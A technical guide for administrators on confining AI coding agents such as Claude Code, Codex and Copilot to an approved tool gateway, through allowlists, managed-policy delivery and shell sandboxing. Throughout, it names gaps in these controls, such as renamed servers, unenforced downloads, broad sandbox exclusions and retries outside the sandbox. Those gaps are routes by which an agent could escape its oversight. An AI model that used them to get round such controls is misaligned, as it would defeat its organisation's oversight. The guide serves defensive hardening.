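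Codex's comparison is also looser than Claude Code's. It checks the command but not its arguments, according to both the code in *Restrict MCP servers from requirements.toml* and OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. A general launcher such as `npx` downloads and runs whichever package its arguments name, so approving `npx` for one server would approve any package that a user configures under that server's name. Administrators should approve a dedicated program instead.

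Even a rule that matches every argument in a command may not determine which code runs. The sample policy in GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* permits `npx @playwright/mcp@latest`, which runs a browser-control package. When the publisher releases a new version, the same command runs different code.

An organisation can reduce these risks by keeping approved local programs in a folder that only administrators can write to and giving each program's full path in the rule. Only administrators can then replace them.

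These problems arise when the policy identifies the gateway by a command, as JFrog's does. An allowlist that contains only the gateway's URL avoids them, because Claude Code then won't load any local server that a user adds.

### The order of checks in Claude Code

Before it loads a server, Claude Code runs three checks.

1. It merges the allowlists from all settings files into one, and the denylists into another. If the administrator has locked the allowlist, it keeps only the administrator's list. It always merges the denylists, so a user can forbid more servers but can't lift a ban.
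2. It compares the server with the denylist. Any match by URL, command or name blocks the server, and no other setting can override this.
3. It compares the server with the allowlist. If nobody has set one, the server loads. Otherwise a remote server has to match a URL entry and a local one a command entry, with names counting only where the list has no entry of the stricter kind.

Claude Code repeats the checks when a user reconnects a server or turns a disabled one back on.

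Several kinds of server skip some or all of them. Servers that run inside the application that started the session skip all three. Examples are the VS Code extension's own server and the connectors the Claude desktop app adds to its local sessions. Neither the allowlist nor the denylist can block these servers, and administrators have to control the desktop app's connectors from the organisation's claude.ai settings.

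Built-in servers are exempt only from the allowlist, so an administrator can still deny them. They include Claude in Chrome and the `ide` server, which connects Claude Code to an open editor. Anthropic also exempts the Slack tools that a Claude Tag session uses to read a thread and post its replies.

The organisation's own servers also skip the allowlist, but the rule has changed twice. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code checked every server in `managed-mcp.json` against any allowlist. Version 2.1.259 exempted servers whose definitions contain no variables, and version 2.1.305 also exempted those that use variables only in their environment settings. Anthropic warns that if an administrator used the allowlist to hold back servers in the file, those servers start loading without any prompt or notice when a user first launches a newer version. An organisation should retest its policy before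 rolling out a new version, because a client update can change what the same policy permits.

A user who tries to add a forbidden server gets an error that mentions enterprise policy. But if a new policy blocks a server the user already had, the server disappears from the list without warning. A developer could easily mistake this for a fault, so Anthropic advises administrators to tell users in advance which servers they will lose.

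### One policy and six servers

The following policy locks the allowlist and permits one address:

```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp-gateway.example.com/*" }
  ]
}
```

Suppose a developer's Claude Code then tries to load six servers.

| Server | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `https://mcp-gateway.example.com/mcp`, which the developer has named `tools` | Loads | The URL matches, and the name makes no difference |
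| `https://mcp-gateway.example.com:8443/mcp` | Does not load | The entry gives a full hostname and no port, so it covers only port 443 |
| `http://mcp-gateway.example.com/mcp` | Does not load | The entry requires HTTPS |
| `https://mcp.sentry.dev/mcp`, which the developer has named `mcp-gateway` and added to an allowlist in their own settings | Does not load | The URL doesn't match, and the lock makes Claude Code ignore the developer's list |
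| A local server started with `npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem .` | Does not load | The list has no command or name entry for a local server to match |
| Claude in Chrome | Loads | Built-in servers skip the allowlist |

The last result is probably not what the administrator intended, since an agent that controls a browser can use many services without the gateway. The administrator can block this built-in server by adding `claude-in-chrome` to the denylist by name. A name is enough here because Anthropic chooses it, not the user.

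The administrator could approve the filesystem server as a local exception by adding its exact command to the allowlist. Other local commands would still fail, but the organisation would have to accept the limits of command matching for this server.

If `managed-mcp.json` replaced the allowlist, the developer could not add any of the first five. The gateway would load from the file, and Claude in Chrome would not load in terminal sessions.

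### Copilot's allowlist and its older registry

GitHub made its managed allowlist for Copilot generally available in August 2026. It uses the same setting names as Claude Code, `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers`. At launch, the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and VS Code enforced the allowlist.

Copilot and Claude Code behave differently despite the shared names. When several sources supply an allowlist, Copilot permits only the servers that all of them permit, while Claude Code without its lock permits a server that any of them permits. Copilot also fails closed when a policy is malformed or Copilot can't verify it. However, administrators can mark Copilot's lists as overridable, which lets a team within the company replace them with its own. An organisation that wants every team to use the gateway should leave that option off.

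Copilot converts each URL to a standard form before comparing it, so a user can't disguise an address by spelling it differently. In GitHub's example, Copilot decodes `%65vil` to `evil`. Copilot also stops a wildcard in the hostname from matching text in the path. Otherwise, an entry covering every subdomain of `example.com` could match an unrelated site with `.example.com` in its path.

The main exception is GitHub's own tool server, which comes with Copilot. An empty allowlist leaves the built-in servers running, and a deny rule can't block them. So even if a company has put GitHub behind its gateway, Copilot still has a direct connection to GitHub that the gateway doesn't log. For those calls, the company has to rely on GitHub's own permissions and records. In cloud sessions, the lists also don't cover servers defined in a repository's custom agent profiles. GitHub suggests blocking those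 servers with a firewall.

Some organisations may still use Copilot's older control, in which the organisation hosts a registry (a catalogue of approved servers) and chooses a policy called "Registry only". GitHub defines this policy as allowing only servers from the registry to run. However, GitHub acknowledges in *MCP private registry enforcement* that the check compares only a server's name or ID, and that users can bypass it by editing configuration files. The policy has the same weakness as a name entry on an allowlist.

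GitHub now recommends the managed allowlist. It keeps the older registry policy in public preview and does not prioritise its development, according to GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company*. The registry policy still has some use because GitHub supports its registry features in more editors, including pre-release versions of Copilot for JetBrains, Eclipse and Xcode. The policy may redirect a developer who doesn't know about the gateway, but a developer can bypass it by editing a file.

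VS Code can have both a managed allowlist and a registry policy. Since version 1.145, the allowlist takes precedence for servers that the editor manages, as Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains. VS Code permits a gateway that is on the allowlist but missing from the registry, and it blocks a server that is in the registry but not on the allowlist. If the administrator removes the allowlist, the registry policy applies again. Users can't broaden the allowlist in their own settings. VS Code also checks commands and URLs again after filling in variables.

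This order of precedence doesn't apply to servers that belong to an Agent Host, the process that runs agent sessions in VS Code. Microsoft cautions that delivering a setting doesn't prove every type of session enforces it the same way, so administrators should test the rule in the type of session their developers use.

VS Code can also run Claude and Codex as agents. They can't enforce Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code disables them by default wherever those settings apply. Since version 1.147, an administrator can permit them by name, but they then run without Copilot's restrictions on tool servers. The administrator then needs another way to restrict them to the gateway.

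### Codex, Cursor and Amp

Codex reads its allowlist from a file called `requirements.toml`. An entry for the gateway has two parts, a name and an identity:

```toml
[mcp_servers.gateway]
identity = { url = "https://mcp-gateway.example.com/mcp" }
```

According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex enables a server only if its name and address both match the rule. In this example, it disables a server called `gateway` at another address, which stops users from bypassing the rule by renaming a server. It also disables a server at the correct address under any other name, so setup instructions have to give the exact name. The January code requires the two URLs to be identical and doesn't support wildcards. If the table of servers is present but empty, Codex disables all servers.

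The developer chose to disable forbidden servers and let Codex start, because otherwise a single leftover entry in a user's settings would stop it from starting. The first version did not tell users why Codex had disabled a server. Codex changes quickly. Releasebot's *Codex Updates &amp; Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.170.0 on 18 November 2026, with experimental support for servers that have the same name in different environments. Because Codex's rule depends partly on names, an administrator should retest it before turning that feature on.

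Cursor offers an allowlist on its Enterprise plan. Cursor's *Model and Integration Management* describes entries for URLs and for commands, both with wildcards. For a local server, Cursor joins the command and its arguments into one string and compares it with the entry. The launcher `npx` may be in different folders on different machines, so Cursor suggests starting the entry with a wildcard, as in `*npx -y @acme/mcp-tool@latest`. However, that entry also accepts a program called `npx` in a folder the user controls. An entry with a full path is stricter, but it works only if the company installs the program in the same place on every machine.

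As in Claude Code, adding a server to Cursor's allowlist doesn't install it, so users have to configure the gateway themselves or get it from a team marketplace. The administrator can also limit which of a server's tools may run. A separate auto-run list uses `server:tool` entries, which identify servers by name, so it isn't a substitute for the URL and command entries.

One gateway may need several entries. JFrog's *Cursor* tells administrators to copy three, one for the URL of JFrog's remote server and two for commands that start its local proxy, Agent Guard. The command entries have the limits of command matching.

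Amp, another coding agent, lets Enterprise administrators supply servers through one setting and allow or block them through another. Amp's *Enterprise Managed Settings* says that both override the user's settings.

| Client and version or date | Control | How it identifies a server | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.305 (November 2026) | Fixed set in `managed-mcp.json` | The administrator defines the servers | In-process servers still load |
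| Claude Code 2.1.305 (November 2026) | Locked allowlist | URL, exact command with arguments, or name | In-process and built-in servers skip it |
| Copilot app, Copilot CLI and VS Code (August 2026) | Managed allowlist | URL, exact command with arguments, or name | GitHub's built-in server always remains available |
| VS Code 1.145 and later | Managed allowlist takes precedence over the registry | As for Copilot | Precedence applies only to servers that the editor manages |
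| Copilot registry policy, including Copilot for JetBrains 1.5.64 and later | "Registry only" (public preview) | Name or ID | Users can bypass it by editing configuration files |
| Codex (allowlist added January 2026) | Allowlist in `requirements.toml` | Name together with URL or command | Does not compare a command's arguments |
| Cursor Enterprise (August 2026) | Team allowlist | URL or full command line, with wildcards | Broad wildcards can admit other programs |
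| Amp Enterprise | Managed servers and permissions | Administrator's permission rules | Applies only to Amp |

All of these rules come from the vendors' own product descriptions. An organisation that permits several clients needs a working rule in each. If a client has no such rule, the organisation has to keep that client off company machines or rely on controls outside it.

### Plugins and tools that are not servers

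A plugin adds features to a client and can bring tool servers with it. In Claude Code, `managed-mcp.json` suppresses these servers, and an allowlist applies to them as it does to servers that users add. The `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` setting can stop users from adding servers directly while still allowing servers from plugins. This suits an organisation that distributes its approved servers as plugins, but it keeps users on the gateway only if the organisation also controls which plugins they can install.

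In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of `strictKnownMarketplaces`, a Copilot setting that limits plugin installation to marketplaces the administrator has listed. An empty list blocks all marketplaces. Administrators can also require or forbid particular plugins, and a repository's defaults can't override that decision. GitHub says the marketplace rule removes the risk of users installing untrusted plugins, but this depends on how well someone reviews the marketplace. The rule checks a plugin's source but not which services it contacts. A plugin can also change after the review, so administrators may want to turn off automatic updates for marketplaces they don't run.

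Codex plugins can include tool servers too. According to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, the plugin determines how such a server starts, and the user's configuration controls only whether it is on and which tools it may use. OpenAI says the Codex allowlist applies to any configured server. An administrator should test whether this covers servers included in plugins.

Some tools don't use a tool server, so these lists don't affect them. VS Code extensions, for example, can add tools directly, and the editor has its own browser tools. Microsoft provides separate policies that turn off extension tools, browser tools and plugins, but notes that Copilot sessions don't enforce every such policy the same way VS Code's older local sessions do. Copilot's managed settings can also stop users from enabling computer use, which lets the agent operate other programs on the machine.

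In Codex, administrators can disable browser use and computer use, and can restrict web search to a stored index so that it doesn't fetch live pages. An organisation that leaves any of these tools on should record it as a route that the gateway doesn't check.

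## Deliver the rule so that users cannot remove it

Developers can remove a client rule if it is in a file they can edit. The administrator has to deliver the rule some other way and know what the client does if the rule fails to arrive. With endpoint-managed delivery, the administrator places the policy on the device, usually through mobile device management (MDM), software for configuring company laptops remotely. With server-managed delivery, the client downloads the policy from the vendor's service after the user signs in. Claude Code and Codex support both methods.

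### Who can change the policy and where it applies

Claude Code accepts endpoint-managed policy as a configuration profile on a Mac or as a value under HKLM, a part of the Windows registry that only administrators can write to. Any system can instead use a file called `managed-settings.json` in a protected folder. For server-managed delivery, an Owner of the company's Claude account enters the same kind of settings in the claude.ai console. This requires a Team or Enterprise plan but no device management.

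Anthropic describes server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On an unmanaged device, a user can bypass them without administrator rights. Anthropic recommends endpoint-managed settings for devices enrolled in MDM because the operating system can stop users from modifying the policy. The copy of server-managed settings that Claude Code saves on the machine lacks this protection, although Anthropic notes that an edit to it lasts only until the next successful download.

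Endpoint-managed policy doesn't reach cloud sessions, because they run on Anthropic's machines and can't read a policy stored on a laptop. Anthropic therefore advises companies whose developers use cloud sessions to configure server-managed settings as well. Cowork, a part of the Claude Desktop app that runs on Claude Code, never downloads server-managed settings from the claude.ai console, but it does read the device's policy when it runs directly on the user's machine.

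| | Endpoint-managed | Server-managed |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the policy | Anyone with administrator rights on the device | Owners of the company's Claude account; a user can also alter the saved copy until the next successful download |
| Terminal, editor extensions and the desktop app's Code tab | Covered | Covered if the user signs in with an eligible account |
| Cloud sessions hosted by Anthropic | Not covered | Covered |
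| Cowork on the user's machine | Covered, unless Cowork runs in a full virtual machine | Not covered |
| When a change arrives | When device management next updates the device | At the next start, or within about an hour in a running session |

Neither method covers Cowork when it runs in a full virtual machine or on Anthropic's remote machines. If an administrator requires the virtual machine for its stronger isolation, the device's Claude Code policy therefore doesn't apply inside it. The organisation has to keep both forms of Cowork disabled or treat them as routes that its client rule doesn't control.

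Some server-managed changes also need the developer's approval. In an interactive session, Claude Code prompts the developer to approve any hook in the policy and exits if the developer refuses. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points. The allowlist does not require approval, so an administrator who needs it to take effect quickly should avoid sending a new hook in the same update.

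### What happens when Claude Code starts

Suppose the company delivers its locked allowlist only through Anthropic's service. When a developer with an Enterprise login starts Claude Code, it does the following.

1. It looks for a policy saved from an earlier session. If it finds one, it applies the saved allowlist immediately and downloads the current policy in the background.
2. If there is no saved policy and the developer signs in during start-up, it waits up to five seconds for the download. If the policy arrives in time, the allowlist is in force from the first screen.
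3. If the five seconds run out, or if the developer was already signed in but has no saved policy, it opens the session while the download continues. The allowlist doesn't apply until the policy arrives.
4. It checks for a new policy every hour while the session is open.

If the download fails, Claude Code continues with the saved policy and shows a warning. If there is no saved policy, it continues without any server-managed settings. A new laptop that can't complete its first download could therefore run Claude Code with no allowlist, and the developer could add any server. Any endpoint-managed policy on the laptop would still apply.

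Claude Code waits for the service to confirm some saved settings before it applies them. If the company supplies the gateway through `managedMcpServers`, Claude Code waits up to 30 seconds for confirmation before it connects to tool servers. If confirmation fails, the session starts without the company's servers. If the saved policy also has a locked, empty allowlist, the developer can use neither the gateway nor their own tool servers. Claude Code also withholds saved proxy addresses, certificates and credentials until the service confirms them, so that a saved value can't redirect or intercept the download.

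Claude Code may be stricter than this for some organisations. Anthropic can itself require the company's policy before a session starts on a Team or Enterprise login. A developer then can't start a session with an expired sign-in, or without a fresh policy or a recent saved copy.

### Make Claude Code exit if the download fails

An administrator can impose a similar requirement by setting `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to true. Claude Code then waits at start-up for a fresh policy and exits if it can't get one. Once the service delivers this setting, Claude Code saves it and applies it at later starts. The first start has no saved copy, so the administrator also has to put the setting in an endpoint-managed policy. The table assumes the administrator has done this and Anthropic has not imposed its own requirement.

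| At start-up | Default | With `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` on the device |
|---|---|---|
| No saved policy, and the download is slow | Opens before the policy applies | Waits |
| No saved policy, and the download fails | Runs without the server-managed policy | Exits |
| Saved policy, and the download fails | Uses the saved policy | Exits |
| The session can't receive server-managed settings, for example because it uses another model provider | Runs without them | Runs without them |

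The drawback is that nobody can start a Claude Code session that needs the policy while `api.anthropic.com` is unreachable. This may add little disruption for developers who use Anthropic's own models, because Claude Code usually sends its model requests to the same address. But a fault that affects only the policy download would also stop them from working. Users can still run the sign-in commands, which helps when the cause is an expired login.

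A company that can put this setting on every device can also put the allowlist there. Claude Code then keeps its basic rule even if a download fails, so the company may not need to accept the outages. The setting is more useful for rules that exist only on the server or change often, such as an urgent ban on one tool server. It applies only at start-up, and a session already running continues if an hourly check fails.

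### Missing and damaged policy files

Endpoint-managed policies can fail too. If `managed-settings.json` is present but isn't valid JSON, Claude Code refuses to start, even if another source supplies a valid policy. If the file is missing, Claude Code runs without it. Developers will therefore quickly notice a damaged file, but a deleted one may go unnoticed until device management replaces it.

If only the root account, the system's administrator, can read the policy file, Claude Code can't read the rules and, if no other administrator-controlled source supplies a policy, starts without them. The file should be readable by everyone and writable only by administrators.

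Snowflake, a data-platform company, makes similar choices for its coding agent. Its *Managed settings (organization policy)* explains that the command-line version runs unmanaged if the policy file doesn't exist. Its *Managed settings* explains that the desktop version enters a restricted mode, which denies actions by default, if the file is malformed or unreadable. An organisation with several clients needs to know how each one responds to a missing file and to a malformed or unreadable one.

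### What happens when Codex starts

Codex can download an administrator's requirements when a user signs in with a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise account. It first looks for a valid saved copy that belongs to that user. If it doesn't find one, it tries to download the requirements.

OpenAI's documentation does not match its code on what happens if the download fails. In its June 2026 documentation, OpenAI describes the cloud policy as "best-effort" and says Codex continues without it if the download fails and there is no valid saved copy. But in February 2026, OpenAI had merged a change titled "Make cloud_requirements fail close", at first only for the command-line version. The March 2026 code tried the download up to five times within 15 seconds. If it still had no policy for an eligible account, it stopped loading Codex's configuration and returned an error.

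The documentation probably describes the older behaviour, so an eligible account should fail closed. The evidence is weaker for the current release, because OpenAI changed how it handles cloud configuration again in May. According to Releasebot, it had reached version 0.170.0 by 18 November. Administrators should check what their installed version does before relying on the cloud policy alone.

The March code also accepted a saved policy for only 30 minutes, whereas Claude Code by default keeps using its saved policy through network failures. Codex refreshed the saved copy every five minutes while running, but an open session did not necessarily adopt each change. *Add cloud-managed config layer support* (2026), by the OpenAI developer joeflorencio-openai, described cloud configuration as a snapshot that Codex downloads, without dynamic reloading. Users may therefore have to restart Codex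 before a new allowlist applies.

The administrator can avoid depending on the download by putting the same allowlist on the device. Codex reads requirements from the cloud, then from macOS device management, then from a system `requirements.toml` file. For each field, it uses the value from the first source that sets one. The device's allowlist therefore applies if the cloud policy is missing, but a cloud allowlist overrides it even when empty, so the administrator has to update both copies.

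The rule has to be in Codex's requirements, not its "managed defaults", because users can change the defaults during a session. On Windows, the defaults file is also in the user's own folder.

Cloud requirements also don't apply to users who sign in with an API key or a personal account. *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (2026) reports that an August release began enforcing local restrictions on sign-in methods and ChatGPT workspaces before Codex uses any stored credential. An organisation could use these restrictions to permit only ChatGPT sign-in to its own workspace. If the restrictions together rule out every sign-in method, Codex denies access.

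### Policies from more than one source

Unlike Codex, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores most settings in the others. Server-managed settings rank first, followed by MDM or operating-system policy and then managed settings files. The HKCU section of the Windows registry, which users can write to, ranks last.

A small change in one source can therefore disable much of another. Suppose a company uses MDM to deliver its locked allowlist and a rule that denies Claude Code's built-in web-fetching tool. Later, an Owner uses the claude.ai console to set a default model for everyone. That server-managed setting makes the server the selected source, so Claude Code stops applying the MDM rule against web fetching. Claude Code doesn't warn the user about this, although its status command lists the MDM policy as skipped.

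The allowlist survives this change in Claude Code 2.1.273 and later, because these versions honour `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` from any source that administrators control. Claude Code takes the allowlist from the highest-ranked of those sources that has one, and blocks every server that any of them denies. In an older version, the same change in the console would have removed the company's allowlist and its lock.

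The lock still has no effect without a list, so an organisation should keep the two together in each source it uses.

The simplest remedy is to use only one source. A company that needs both methods, for example because its developers also run cloud sessions, can either put the complete policy in each or set `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge`, available since version 2.1.242. With `merge`, most settings take the value from the higher-ranked source, ordinary lists combine, and locks take their strictest value. The administrator has to set this option in the highest-ranked source, and also in the MDM policy for machines that never receive server-managed settings. Merging also adds permissions and hooks from lower-ranked sources, so it is safe only if administrators control those sources.

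The `managed-mcp.json` file is separate from this ranking, and Claude Code still applies it when server-managed settings are in effect. The file is therefore a good choice for the gateway rule on company laptops, while server-managed settings cover cloud sessions.

### Documented gaps and their remedies

Other gaps arise when a session can't receive the company's policy or when a user can write to the place that holds it.

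| Gap in Claude Code | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The session uses another model provider, such as Amazon Bedrock | Claude Code doesn't download server-managed settings from Anthropic | Put the policy on the device, or deliver it through a Claude apps gateway |
| An automated job uses an API key from a separate organisation | The job doesn't receive the main organisation's policy | Put a policy file on the machine that runs the job, or give the job a login token for the main organisation |
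| The user signs in to another organisation or a personal account | The company's server-managed policy doesn't apply | Set the permitted login organisation in the device's policy |
| Claude Code runs in Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) | By default it ignores the Windows policy | Turn on `wslInheritsWindowsSettings` in an administrator-controlled Windows policy |
| The company stores its policy under HKCU | The user can change the policy without administrator rights | Use HKLM |
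| The client is out of date | It ignores settings introduced in later versions | Set a minimum version and remove old copies |

The first gap matters even for a company that uses only Anthropic's models. Claude Code skips the download if the user's shell selects another provider or a different API address. The company can't correct this with a server-managed setting because the setting would arrive in that download. It can instead put `allowedProviders` in the device's policy, which makes Claude Code version 2.1.285 or later refuse sessions with other providers.

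The Claude apps gateway in the table is separate from a tool gateway. A company runs it between Claude Code and the model provider, and it can deliver the company's policy to users who sign in through it. In most cases, Claude Code exits if it can't download the policy from this gateway at start-up, so the company has to keep the gateway running for developers to start work.

Automated build and test jobs, often called continuous integration (CI) jobs, can miss the policy. A job receives settings from the organisation that owns its API key, and a key created in the Claude Console belongs to a Console organisation, not to the company's claude.ai organisation. Some other credentials, including keys supplied by a helper script, don't trigger a policy download at all. Administrators can avoid both problems by putting a policy file on the build machine, for example by including it in the standard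 image that build machines often start from.

WSL runs Linux programs on a Windows computer. By default, Claude Code inside WSL reads only the Linux policy folder, and Anthropic warns that users can write to that folder. The inheritance setting makes Claude Code read the protected Windows policy instead of relying on the Linux copy. The company has to put this setting in HKLM or the protected Windows file because Anthropic's server can't deliver it. Claude Desktop turns off its own WSL sessions by default on devices it recognises as managed, and an administrator should add the inheritance setting before turning them on.

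Old versions of Claude Code are a problem because the gateway policy relies on recent settings such as `managedMcpServers`. The setting `requiredMinimumVersion` stops older copies from starting but doesn't close sessions that are already open. If the administrator enters an invalid version, Claude Code ignores the requirement. Copies that predate `requiredMinimumVersion` can't enforce it, so the company also has to update or remove them through device management.

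### Administrator rights, other clients and unmanaged devices

A developer with administrator rights can change an endpoint-managed policy. Anthropic notes that device management can redeploy the policy on a schedule, but the developer can still use Claude Code between updates. A company can have Claude Code log changes to its managed settings file, but this doesn't prevent them, and it doesn't cover changes to an MDM profile or registry policy.

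The most direct remedy is for developers to work without permanent administrator rights. This also stops an agent running under the same account from editing a protected policy. Developers who need these rights for particular tasks could do that work on a separate machine or receive the rights temporarily.

Endpoint protection also can't make a different client obey Claude Code's policy. Similarly, OpenAI publishes Codex's source code, so a developer could compile a version without the policy checks. Codex signs its saved cloud policy, but the signing key is part of the program, so the signature mainly protects against casual editing.

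Application control can stop some of these programs by having the operating system run only approved software, which it may identify by the publisher's signature or the file's hash. An organisation can use it to block modified clients, unapproved agents and old versions of Claude Code. It works less well on developers' machines, where people compile and run new programs every day. An agent written in Python may also run inside an approved interpreter unless the control checks scripts. Someone with administrator rights may be able to turn the control off.

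To block unmanaged devices, the company can have its identity provider check that a device is enrolled before issuing a token, for example by looking for a certificate that device management installed. If the company applies this check to the gateway and to its Claude and ChatGPT accounts, a developer can't sign in to them from a home computer. Services that accept calls only from the gateway will also reject direct calls from that computer.

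Device-based sign-in identifies the device but not necessarily the program that is using it. An unapproved client on an enrolled laptop may still be able to sign in, and a token copied from that laptop may work elsewhere unless the company binds tokens to devices. Device-based sign-in also doesn't affect a personal account with another model provider. Tenant restrictions on the company's network can block personal accounts if the provider supports such restrictions, but they don't cover a home computer on its own connection.

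## Confine the processes the agent starts

A locked client rule doesn't restrict the agent's shell. If a developer still has a personal token for the company's error-reporting service, the agent can use it with `curl`, a command-line program for web requests, to fetch reports without going through the gateway.

A sandbox is more reliable than a rule that forbids `curl`, because the agent could make the same request from a script or a build file. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks the text of a command against its permission rules before the command starts, whereas the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running command and every process it starts.

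### How a sandboxed command reaches the network

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once it is on, a shell command that needs the network goes through these steps.

1. Claude Code starts the command without a direct route to the network. On Linux and in WSL2, the current version of WSL, it puts the command in a separate network namespace, an isolated set of network connections that doesn't include the machine's own. On a Mac, it uses Apple's Seatbelt framework to block connections other than the one to the sandbox's proxy.
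2. It sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which tell programs to use this proxy. The proxy runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox.
3. The program asks the proxy to connect it to a host, and the proxy compares the hostname with the allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user decides whether to permit a new host.
4. The proxy looks up the address of a permitted host. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the machine itself or the address from which cloud machines obtain their credentials. Otherwise it passes the traffic through.

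Many programs follow the proxy variables, including `curl`, npm, and Git over HTTPS. A program that ignores them can't connect, even to a permitted host. This makes the sandbox much stronger than the variables alone, but it also breaks most database drivers and plain `ssh`. Traffic that doesn't use TCP, such as `ping`, can't leave the sandbox either.

The sandbox also limits where commands can write. By default, they can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. Even in those locations, the sandbox blocks changes to the files Claude Code loads its settings and tool servers from. Otherwise, a command could add a server or an automatic script that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox.

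### Settings that make the sandbox binding

To require the sandbox, an administrator delivers a policy like this one through managed settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true,
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org", "git.example.com"]
    }
  }
}
```

Without `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required package is missing or the platform has no sandbox. With the setting on, it exits at startup instead.

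Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops the agent from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. By default, the agent can request such a retry, and in some modes no person has to approve it. For example, an existing rule that permits `curl` commands also approves retrying them outside the sandbox.

With `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, the proxy refuses any host that the administrator hasn't listed, and developers can't extend the list or redirect commands to their own proxy. The list doesn't need to include the gateway or the model provider, because Claude Code itself connects to both from outside the sandbox. The administrator should also leave out the services behind the gateway so that shell commands can't reach their APIs.

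| Action | Result under this policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs `npm install` | Reaches the package registry | The host is on the list, and npm uses the proxy |
| The agent runs `curl` against the error-reporting service | Fails | The host is not on the list |
| A build script starts a program that contacts the same service | Fails | The limits apply to every process the command starts |
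| The agent runs a database client that ignores the proxy variables | Fails, even for a listed host | The command has no direct route |
| The agent uses Claude Code's built-in web-fetching tool | Depends on the permission rules | The tool runs outside the sandbox |
| An approved local tool server contacts the error-reporting service | Connects | Local servers run outside the sandbox |
| The developer types the same `curl` command at Claude Code's shell prompt | Usually connects | Commands that users type usually run outside the sandbox |

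The policy still lets developers exempt commands from the sandbox by listing them in `excludedCommands`. With the retry disabled in managed settings, Claude Code version 2.1.285 or later ignores exclusions in a repository's files, so a downloaded project can't exempt its own commands. It still applies exclusions in the developer's personal settings, and Anthropic offers no managed-only lock for them. A developer who excludes `curl *` therefore lets the agent run `curl` without the sandbox's restrictions.

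Many developers will have a legitimate reason to exclude a command from the sandbox. Docker, which runs programs in containers, doesn't work inside it, and neither does Git over SSH on a Mac. But a broad exclusion can let the agent escape the sandbox. If the administrator excludes `docker compose *`, for example, the agent can write the file that defines what Docker runs and then run it with the developer's full access. When a tool needs only one more folder or host, permitting that and keeping the tool sandboxed is safer. For Git on a Mac, Anthropic suggests switching the connection to HTTPS.

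### What runs outside Claude Code's sandbox

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files, fetching pages and searching the web follow permission rules instead. Local tool servers, hooks and helper scripts run with the developer's full access, as do any processes started by a "mod", a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code. Computer use, if the administrator permits it, is also outside the sandbox.

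These are exempt programs in Anderson's sense, so the administrator needs another control for each. The client allowlist from the earlier section can block local tool servers, and permission rules can restrict the web tools. However, a managed rule that allows the web-fetching tool to read a site also adds that site to the sandbox's permitted domains. An administrator who meant only to let the agent read documentation may also let shell commands send data to the same host.

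On native Windows, Claude Code has no sandbox. If the administrator sets `failIfUnavailable` through server-managed settings, which apply to everyone in the organisation, native Windows users can't start Claude Code. The company can deliver the sandbox policy only to Macs and Linux machines, or have Windows developers run Claude Code in WSL2 or a container. WSL2 also needs an optional filter to stop sandboxed commands from starting Windows programs on the host.

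The sandbox helps contain an agent that is mistaken or following planted instructions, because those instructions can't give the agent's shell commands a network route that the sandbox doesn't allow. It isn't meant to stop the developer, who can run the same commands in any other terminal.

### Keep credentials away from shell commands

By default, sandboxed commands can read most files on the computer, including saved passwords and keys. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so the administrator has to name each file and environment variable.

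A `deny` entry blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, or removes a variable before each command runs. A `mask` entry gives a command a placeholder instead of the real credential. When the command sends a request to a permitted host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value. The command can authenticate without holding a secret it could log or send elsewhere.

For services behind the gateway, `deny` is the better choice. Masking the developer's old token for the error-reporting service would hide its value, but the agent could still use the token to call the service directly if the service's host were on the allowed list. Masking suits credentials that commands need, such as a token for a private package registry. The administrator should name the hosts that may receive the real value, because otherwise the proxy substitutes it in requests to every permitted domain.

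Masking requires `network.tlsTerminate`, an experimental setting that makes the proxy decrypt traffic to replace the placeholder. If the setting is off, the server receives the placeholder and authentication fails, but the secret stays safe. An administrator can also mask only part of a file by giving a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default lets commands read the real file, which can expose the secret.

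Neither kind of entry restricts Claude Code's file-reading tool. The agent could use that tool to read a token that its shell commands can't, so the administrator also needs a permission rule that blocks the file.

### Codex's network rules

Codex is stricter by default. It sandboxes the commands it runs on a user's machine and gives them no network access unless the user enables or approves it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex also has a sandbox for native Windows.

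Turning the network on gives commands unrestricted access unless a network policy is also active. The administrator can impose one in `requirements.toml`:

```toml
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]

[experimental_network]
enabled = true
managed_allowed_domains_only = true
allowed_domains = ["registry.npmjs.org", "git.example.com"]
```

The first line rules out `danger-full-access`, the mode that removes the sandbox. The other settings restrict commands to the administrator's domains if the developer turns on network access, but they don't turn it on. OpenAI warns against making an empty managed list exclusive, because domains that users add then have no effect.

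Codex can prompt the user to let a command run outside the sandbox. Its granular approval policy can reject such requests automatically, but the administrator should test whether the company's requirements prevent users from choosing a looser policy. The administrator can also limit which permission profiles users may select, using a managed list described in OpenAI's *Permissions*. Codex denies every profile missing from the list, including built-in ones and any that OpenAI adds later.

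### Put the whole client in a container or virtual machine

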